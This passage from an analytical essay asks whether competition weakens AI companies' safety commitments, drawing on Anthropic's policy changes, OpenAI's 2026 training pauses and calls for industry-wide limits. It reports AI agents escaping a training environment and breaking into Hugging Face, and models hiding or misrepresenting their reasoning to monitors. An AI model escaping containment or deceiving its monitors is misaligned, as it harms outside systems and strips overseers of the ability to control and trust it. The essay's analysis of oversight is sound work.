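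Besides competition, Anthropic blamed the uncertain tests and a political climate hostile to regulation. It added that a single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, and cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that nobody can yet protect a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. A monopolist would face the same technical problem, but it could stop and wait for a solution without worrying that a competitor would carry on.

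Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which a careless rival forces it to drop a safeguard, "has not yet arisen". It said it had maintained its existing safeguards on its own without undue burden. It withdrew the promise because it expected that competition would later make the promise too hard to keep. This is strong evidence that fear of rivals can weaken a policy on catastrophic risk, even at a company known for caution, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had tested any model less.

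The new policy still contains some promises to wait.

| Anthropic's situation | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can contain the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and to delay until it can |
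| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak protections | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic doesn't list the last situation, but it is the one people have in mind when they worry about a race. In that situation, the company would still maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons and publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It could decide how long to wait. By July 2026 Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, and the policy still had a separate appendix of commitments related to competitors.

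### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic declined to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public, citing a leap in the model's ability to hack into software. It instead gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. The company's announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

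Microsoft had also restricted Bing at first, but anyone could join its waiting list. Anthropic chose users who could fix the weaknesses that the model might help criminals exploit. It kept a leading product from ordinary customers for six to ten weeks, in a very competitive market, before the public had suffered any known harm from it. No company showed that much restraint in the four chatbot launches.

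The case is less useful as a test of competition, though. If the model really was such a leap, Anthropic could probably wait two months and stay ahead, so we would expect it to be patient even if rivals strongly influenced its decisions. By June it may have finished the safeguards, or it may have wanted the customers. To learn whether concern about severe harm can outweigh competition, we would need to see a company hold back a dangerous model while a rival was selling one just as good.

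### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI came closer to that test in the summer of 2026. In August, according to Curi and colleagues, its AI agents escaped the environment meant to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources to safety. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that it was also slowing the release of new models. OpenAI says it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training environment.

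*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says that Anthropic also reported slowing some of its training to improve safety. Two close competitors therefore slowed part of their work within a few weeks, without any binding agreement. That is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents a company from stopping at all.

OpenAI may not have given up much by pausing. It launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, about two weeks after reports of the first pause. Five days later it revealed that a still stronger, unreleased model had solved a famous mathematical problem. In BFM.ru's *OpenAI заявила о паузе в гонке ИИ, но эксперты ей не поверили*, a Russian report on the September pause, experts doubted that the company would let its competitors gain time and suspected that publicity was part of the motive. OpenAI was also short of computing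 power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. If a pause in training freed some chips for existing customers, OpenAI gave up less than it appeared to.

Both of OpenAI's pauses also followed an accident, much as Microsoft's cap on conversations followed the Sydney incident. Responding after an accident works only if the accident is small enough to recover from.

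Unlike the chatbots' failures, these accidents happened before any launch. Sydney could do little harm until people could talk to it, but an agent that can break into other companies' computers is dangerous while its developer is still training it. A law that requires a safety report at launch comes too late to prevent harm during training. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warned that companies had often not deployed safeguards on the models they used internally. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development only for systems at its highest level of danger, which OpenAI said none of its models had reached.

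### The staff who doubt their own models

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI described serious doubts about the companies' strongest unreleased models. According to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, and others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to use the most capable models only internally. Several people feared that executives would choose profit over safety.

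The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say what share of the staff agree with them. But they spoke before a launch, so hindsight can't have influenced which warnings became public, as it may have with Bing and Bard. If the companies release these models, outsiders can compare the objections with what happens.

Mills's sources warn that the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or give a misleading account of it to the people monitoring them. More days of testing will achieve little if a model can conceal what the testers are looking for. The companies may need better methods, which could take much longer to develop than the few weeks at stake in the chatbot launches.

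OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", that it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. The companies hadn't released the models in question by then, which was consistent with these statements but also with waiting until a competitor forced a decision.

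### Does a call for joint limits concede the point?

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, published a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

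*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman and Brockman want shared rules partly so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. In September, Dario Amodei had already called on the industry to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom and make the dangers worse. Semafor reported that he and Google DeepMind's chief executive had both suggested that no company could slow development without help from regulators. The leaders of three competing companies describe the same pressure that people see in the chatbot launches, and they think it applies to much more dangerous systems.

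This implies that a company loses ground by holding back alone, but not that holding back alone is impossible. Whether a company can do it depends partly on how long it has to wait. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. If it stops for one month while the rival continues at the same pace, it is still three months ahead. If it stops for a year, it ends up eight months behind. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 show that a company can withstand a short pause, but not that it would accept a long one.

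Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control. Taken literally, that promise doesn't depend on what anyone else does. But Constantin points out that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Without a stated limit, nobody can tell when OpenAI would have to keep its promise.

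Executives may also have selfish reasons for blaming competition. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that when Amodei called for a slower race, his company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. A limit that stops everyone can preserve the leader's position. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies were to blame for the race because they had stalled regulation for years. If he's right, they can't cite competition as something that merely happened to them.

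A company's support for binding rules is better evidence of sincerity than a general appeal to its rivals. Amodei proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). They include outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees and a speed limit on AI that improves itself, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Such rules would constrain Anthropic even while it was ahead. But supporting them requires little of the company until a legislature takes them up, so its lobbying over an actual bill will be more informative.

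Any joint limit would also need a measurement that competitors trust. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But according to Constantin, it also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Perplexity doesn't measure that directly. Safety is even harder to measure. Cotra warns that there is no settled way to test whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so outside auditors don't yet have clear claims to check. Until they do, a company that slows down under an agreement will largely have to trust that its rivals are being cautious too.
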